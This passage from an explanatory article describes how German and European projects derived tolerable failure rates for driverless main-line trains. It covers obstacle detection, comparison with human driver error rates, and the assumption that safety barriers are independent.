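Engineers can't confirm the stricter limit by running trains, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 trains running day and night for over 340 years. They instead calculate the failure rate from the design and the known reliability of its parts.

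That works for a relay that wears out at random, but less well for what the regulation calls systematic failures, which recur under the same combination of inputs. A camera system that mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow will make the same mistake whenever the light is the same. For these failures, the regulation relies on quality controls during development, as set out in recognised standards. A low calculated failure rate is therefore weak evidence that an AI system will make few mistakes, unless the development process also guards against them.

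### How ATO-RISK set requirements for driverless trains

According to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), a German article on detecting collisions, more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities use driverless trains, but the only comparable main-line network belongs to the mining company Rio Tinto in Australia. Main-line trains run faster than metros, often on tracks that people and animals can reach, so someone or something has to watch the line ahead.

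The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned the ATO-RISK project to find out how safe automatic train operation (ATO) must be before it can replace the driver. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe the project in the conference volume *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (Oetting and Milius, eds., 2023). No finished system existed, so they analysed functions, such as obstacle detection, without assuming any particular technology.

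They began by looking for existing rules.

| Danger | How the team treated it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or smoke on a passenger train | Code of practice | A European standard already covers trains without trained staff on board |
| Person on the track as a train enters a station | Code of practice | Rules for driverless metros apply, because speeds and braking are similar |
| Person on the track as a train passes through a station | Explicit analysis | Main-line trains pass much faster than metros |
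| Child or disabled person on the open track | Explicit analysis | No suitable code or reference system |
| Trespasser or suicidal person on the open track | Code of practice | The law forbids people to enter the track |

The judgement in the last row is the most debatable. A law against trespassing may settle who is to blame for a collision, but trespassers can still be hit. The team recommended detecting them as well as possible, but derived no failure rate for doing so. This omission may make little practical difference, because a camera that can see a child can usually see an adult trespasser too. But a system could meet every numerical requirement without anyone having shown that it protects trespassers as well as a driver does.

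Where no code or reference system was available, the team derived a requirement in these steps:

1. List what the train must do, such as detecting an obstacle on the track.
2. Ask how each function could fail and what kind of accident could follow.
3. Put the accident in a severity class. The classes describe typical accidents, and their developers checked them against the accident database of Germany's national railway.
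4. Identify barriers, meaning anything outside the function that could prevent the accident or make it milder.
5. Use the severity and the barriers to read off a tolerable failure rate from a table in a German standard.

The team used this partly qualitative method because Germany lacked the data to estimate every number a full calculation would need. Experts have to judge which severity class fits and how much protection a barrier gives. To allow for error, the developers of the classes assumed an accident more severe than average but still plausible.

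The method still depends partly on the old system. According to Braband and colleagues, the table reflects the level of safety that Germans already accept for signalling and train control on long-distance lines. That is a better starting point than the county office has, because railways record their serious accidents. But the table was designed for technical equipment, and here it sets requirements for a job that a person used to do.

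### Checking the result against the human driver

German law also requires the driverless train to be at least as safe as today's railway if recognised technical rules can't show that the train is safe. The team therefore used two published methods to estimate how often drivers make mistakes. It chose the average driver as the point of comparison, to represent the railway as a whole.

The German method comes from Hinzen's 1993 doctoral thesis, which builds on figures from the nuclear industry. It assigns an error probability according to the type of task, the working conditions and the driver's stress. A British method called RARA starts with one of eight types of task and then adjusts for conditions that make errors more likely, such as shift work or very little time to react.

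Hinzen's method gives a 2 in 1,000 probability of error for a driver faced with a clearly recognisable obstacle. The team halved this to 1 in 1,000 because Hinzen had deliberately assumed that people make many mistakes. That assumption is cautious when deciding whether to rely on a driver as a safeguard, but lenient when the figure sets the standard for a machine, because a higher assumed error rate for the driver allows the machine more errors too.

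RARA gives between 2.9 and 8.6 errors per 1,000 for the same task, depending on whether the analyst gives the adverse conditions a weight of 25% or 50%. A requirement to match the driver could therefore vary almost ninefold with the method and weights. For objects that the driver can't immediately identify, the gap between RARA and Hinzen widened to as much as a factor of 100, and RARA gave error probabilities of up to 1, meaning certain error. The team thought RARA more realistic for these objects, because Hinzen concentrates on errors in processing what the driver has seen and mostly leaves out errors in seeing.

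These are errors per task, while equipment requirements are stated in failures per hour. To compare them, an analyst needs to know how often drivers face the task. If a driver meets a recognisable obstacle once in 1,000 hours, an error probability of 3 in 1,000 gives three failures per million hours. If the driver meets one every 100 hours, the rate is 30 per million hours. Reconstructing the old error rate therefore requires the same kind of exposure record that the robotaxi comparisons needed.

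The team counted the results as consistent if they agreed to within a factor of about ten, and reports that they did wherever it could compare them. It defends this tolerance by citing an earlier test of Hinzen's method, in which the method predicted about 3.6 times as many train collisions as occurred. Such a check can reveal a requirement that is 100 times too lax, but it is too coarse to reveal one that is three times too lax or to support a claim that driverless trains will be, say, 20% safer than drivers.

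Braband and colleagues nevertheless expect driverless trains to be safer than today's, because they made cautious assumptions throughout and because developers must follow the relevant standards. That is plausible for ordinary equipment, but they acknowledge that for AI-based obstacle detection, engineers will have to set measures and thresholds case by case, using tests that together cover every relevant situation. A safety argument must therefore derive a tolerable failure rate and then show that a real system meets it, which is harder.

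### What later European work found

A larger European project has since analysed other parts of a driverless train. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025) covers the modules that drive the train, respond to incidents in place of staff, and exchange data with the trackside. The contributors came from train makers and railway operators, including Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom and the German, French and Swiss railways. They left obstacle detection and remote driving to other teams.

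The team did not find a suitable reference system for any of the dangers. Driverless metros were too different in how and where they run, although their safety analyses provided ideas. Codes of practice covered only a few dangers. For instance, the rules for automatic train protection already cover speeding, because that equipment stops a train that goes too fast no matter who or what is driving. But most codes are written for trains with drivers, so the team had to make explicit estimates for most of the dangers.

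It started from the limits in Regulation 402/2013 and relaxed them wherever an independent barrier would help. For example, a train whose brakes fail to hold it at a station can roll away and injure passengers only if the track slopes. Suppose a failure could kill several people, but separate equipment would prevent 99 in 100 of the resulting accidents. The function could then fail 100 times as often, once per 10 million hours instead of once per billion, without raising the risk. If the equipment actually prevented only 90 in 100, accidents would be ten times as frequent as the limit allows.

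The calculation also requires the barrier to be independent of the function that fails. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* also relies on independence in its analysis of slow driverless freight trains. It proposes three independent detection modules, each with two channels, and finds the risk acceptable under assumptions it calls "not unreasonable". Suppose that two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000. If half of each detector's misses are caused by fog that blinds both at once, both miss the same obstacle about once in 200. Independence is therefore one of the assumptions that most needs testing. Foreste and colleagues assumed that their barriers were fully independent, and many of them were originally designed for trains with drivers.

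The designers had assumed that the driving module needed only the lowest level of safety engineering, partly to keep it compatible with trains that still have a driver. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that this was enough and asked for design changes, such as further independent barriers or a second module to supervise the dangerous commands. A comparison with human drivers might not have revealed the problem, because a driver in the cab can step in when the module fails, and a driverless train has nobody to do so.

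An earlier European project had raised some of the same concerns about the driving module. Its safety experts gave the designers a list of dangers but had little other contact with them, and several problems remained in the next version of the specification.
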